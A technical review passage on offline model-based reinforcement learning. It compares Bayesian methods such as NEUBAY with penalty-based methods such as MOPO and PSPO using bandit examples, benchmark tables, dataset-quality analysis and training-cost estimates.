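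The Bayesian agent trains without the penalty. Each imagined episode uses a single reward model for all 100 pulls. The unrecorded lever is better in some models and worse in others, so the agent earns the most on average by trying it a few times and then committing to whichever lever seems better. The table shows the value of this strategy for the five payout rates on which Ni and colleagues tested their agents. It assumes, for simplicity, that ten tries always reveal the better lever.

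| True rate of the unrecorded lever | Recorded lever only | Ten tries, then the better lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 48 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 |

Trying the lever loses at most about 5 and can gain 49. At a rate of 0.55, ten tries would be too few to tell the levers apart. The trained agents showed the same pattern, with the Bayesian agent slightly behind when the unrecorded lever was worse and well ahead when it was clearly better. Ni and colleagues also prove that, for lopsided data of this kind, the policy that does best on average can beat the policy with the best worst case by a definite margin.

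The bandit favours exploration because a bad pull loses very little reward and the agent has 100 pulls in which to use what it learns. One lever is missing from the log, so the ensemble's predictions for it depend on the networks' starting weights and how they extrapolate. Those predictions happened to include both better and worse outcomes. If every network had predicted a rate of about 0.2, the agent would have had no reason to try the lever, and if they had all predicted 0.8, it would have tried the lever with too much confidence.

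NEUBAY applies the same idea to robots, but adaptation seems to explain only part of its results. Ni and colleagues retrained it with a policy that sees only the current state and so can't adapt to what happened earlier in the episode.

| Benchmark | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| D4RL Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 36.4 |
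| D4RL AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 1.3 |

Policies without memory kept most of the score on the locomotion benchmarks and did slightly better than policies with memory on NeoRL. Long rollouts, which remove much of the overestimation at the ends of short ones, probably matter more than memory on these benchmarks. On AntMaze, almost all of the score depended on memory. The goal's exact position varies slightly from episode to episode and the robot can't see it, so it helps for the policy to remember where the robot has been.

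NEUBAY also retains some pessimism, because it computes its value targets by drawing two of ten Q-networks at random and using the lower estimate. Ni and colleagues say this may cause mild underestimation, although they found that it plays a secondary role. Some Bayesian methods, such as PhyB from *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, retain much more pessimism.

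### Which datasets favour going without a penalty

Judging from the bandit problem, leaving out the penalty should help most where the recorded behaviour is poor. Ni and colleagues tested this by sorting their 33 datasets into three groups and counting how often NEUBAY was among the best methods in each. A method counted as among the best if a statistical test could not distinguish it from the one with the highest average.

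| Type of data | Examples | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | D4RL random, NeoRL low, most of Adroit | 5 of 11 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | D4RL medium-replay and medium-expert | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | D4RL medium, NeoRL medium and high, most of AntMaze | 3 of 15 |

Data coverage appears to matter at least as much as data quality. The share is highest in the middle group, where the data are both decent and varied. With narrow data, the ensemble may not include any model close to the truth, and averaging over wrong models doesn't produce a good policy. Ni and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that current ensembles represent the plausible models poorly when the data are narrow.

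The test is easier to pass for a method with noisy results. On Hopper random, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 and the best method 33.4, but NEUBAY's standard deviation was 28.5, so the test finds no significant difference between them. The published averages and standard deviations imply that this dataset is one of the five counted as successes in the low-quality group. NEUBAY had the highest average outright on 7 of the 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3 of those. The paper also presents a gain from 74.1 to 91.3 on a second pen dataset as an advance, but it is an advance only among model-based methods, because the model-free method ReBRAC scored 102.8.

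A penalty doesn't rule out large improvements over the behaviour recorded in a low-quality dataset. In the smallest AntMaze maze with varied start positions, the recorded episodes average a score of 1.0. NEUBAY reached 74.4 there, and a penalized method reached 81.7.

### Good scores from staying near the data

Li and colleagues' work on wrong rewards, described earlier, implies that a heavily penalized policy can also score well on benchmarks just by staying near sensible recorded behaviour, whether or not its model helps. Half of each D4RL medium-expert dataset comes from an expert, so a policy that stays close to that half will score well. That fits the NEUBAY sweep, in which heavy penalties hardly affected the medium-expert scores.

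A designer can check for this by setting the recorded rewards to zero or shuffling them between transitions, replacing the model's reward predictions to match, and retraining. If the policy still scores 100, neither the reward nor planning in the model contributed much. A drop to 20 would show that the reward mattered, but not that the model was accurate.

The jumping and angled-running tasks come close to such a check, because their rewards differ from the ones that produced the behaviour.

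| Task | Average recorded episode | Best recorded episode | Best model-free method | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, jumping | −1,023 | 1,809 | 1,070 | 4,017 |
| Four-legged robot, running at 30° | 867 | 2,312 | 2,333 | 2,531 |

On the jumping task, MOPO's return was more than twice that of the best recorded episode, which staying near the data can't easily explain. Without the penalty, the average return was negative. These results are some of the strongest evidence that combining a model with a penalty can achieve what neither can alone. On the running task, MOPO's return was only 9% higher than the best episode's.

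However, the result doesn't show what the penalty prevented. The unpenalized policy may have exploited errors in the model, as the theory assumes, or its Q-values may have exploded at edge-of-reach states, as Sims and colleagues later found on D4RL. Either could make returns vary by thousands between seeds.

Yu and colleagues also tested where generalization fails. A policy trained with MOPO on the same forward-running data could run at 45 degrees about as well as the best recorded episode, but it failed at 60 and 90 degrees. They say it failed because those tasks require states that lie completely outside the data.

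### Applied problems

Applied problems often involve real randomness, unlike the locomotion benchmarks. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* includes a simulated financial task in which an agent has to sell a holding of currency within a fixed time, while the exchange rate fluctuates randomly but tends to return to its long-run average. The policy that produced the log chose to hold rather than sell 80% of the time, so the data contain relatively few sales. PSPO earned higher and steadier returns than MOPO, COMBO and two model-free methods, which had trouble converging.

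That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but the task reveals a weakness in MOPO's penalty. MOPO penalizes the largest predicted deviation, which includes the random movement of the exchange rate. If the rate moves the same way whatever the agent does, the penalty is nearly the same for every action and doesn't indicate where the model is wrong. If the episode ends once the agent has sold everything, the penalty also favors selling early, because that avoids the penalties on later steps.

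On hardware, Suh and colleagues tested their distance-based penalty with a robot that pushes a box. Physical trials like this one change the balance between penalties and exploration, because a mistake can cost more than the reward it forfeits. Suppose a familiar stride earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps and an unfamiliar one would earn 1.5, but has some probability $q$ of causing an immediate fall that ends the episode. Counting only the reward, the unfamiliar stride is worth trying when

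$$1{,}500\,(1-q) > 1{,}000,$$

which means when $q$ is below 33%. If a fall also causes damage worth 5,000 points, the condition becomes $1{,}500(1-q) - 5{,}000q > 1{,}000$, and the limit drops to 7.7%.

A Bayesian agent can make this calculation only if the reward includes the damage and some of its models predict the fall. If no model predicts it, $q$ is effectively zero during training and the robot tries the stride. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend their approach for settings where the agent can adapt during use, and suggest bringing back an uncertainty penalty where safety is critical. The penalty would help in this example only if the networks disagreed about the unfamiliar stride.

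Training time may also limit what a team can try. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* reports that each training iteration on one graphics card takes 112 milliseconds for PSPO, 81 for PMDB and 7 for a simple model-free method. Over 2 million iterations, these add up to about 62, 45 and 4 hours. Testing three values of the penalty weight or a similar setting, with three seeds each, would take more than three weeks on that card with PSPO and about a day and a half with the model-free method. After training, PSPO picks an action in 3 milliseconds because the policy no longer needs the dynamics models.
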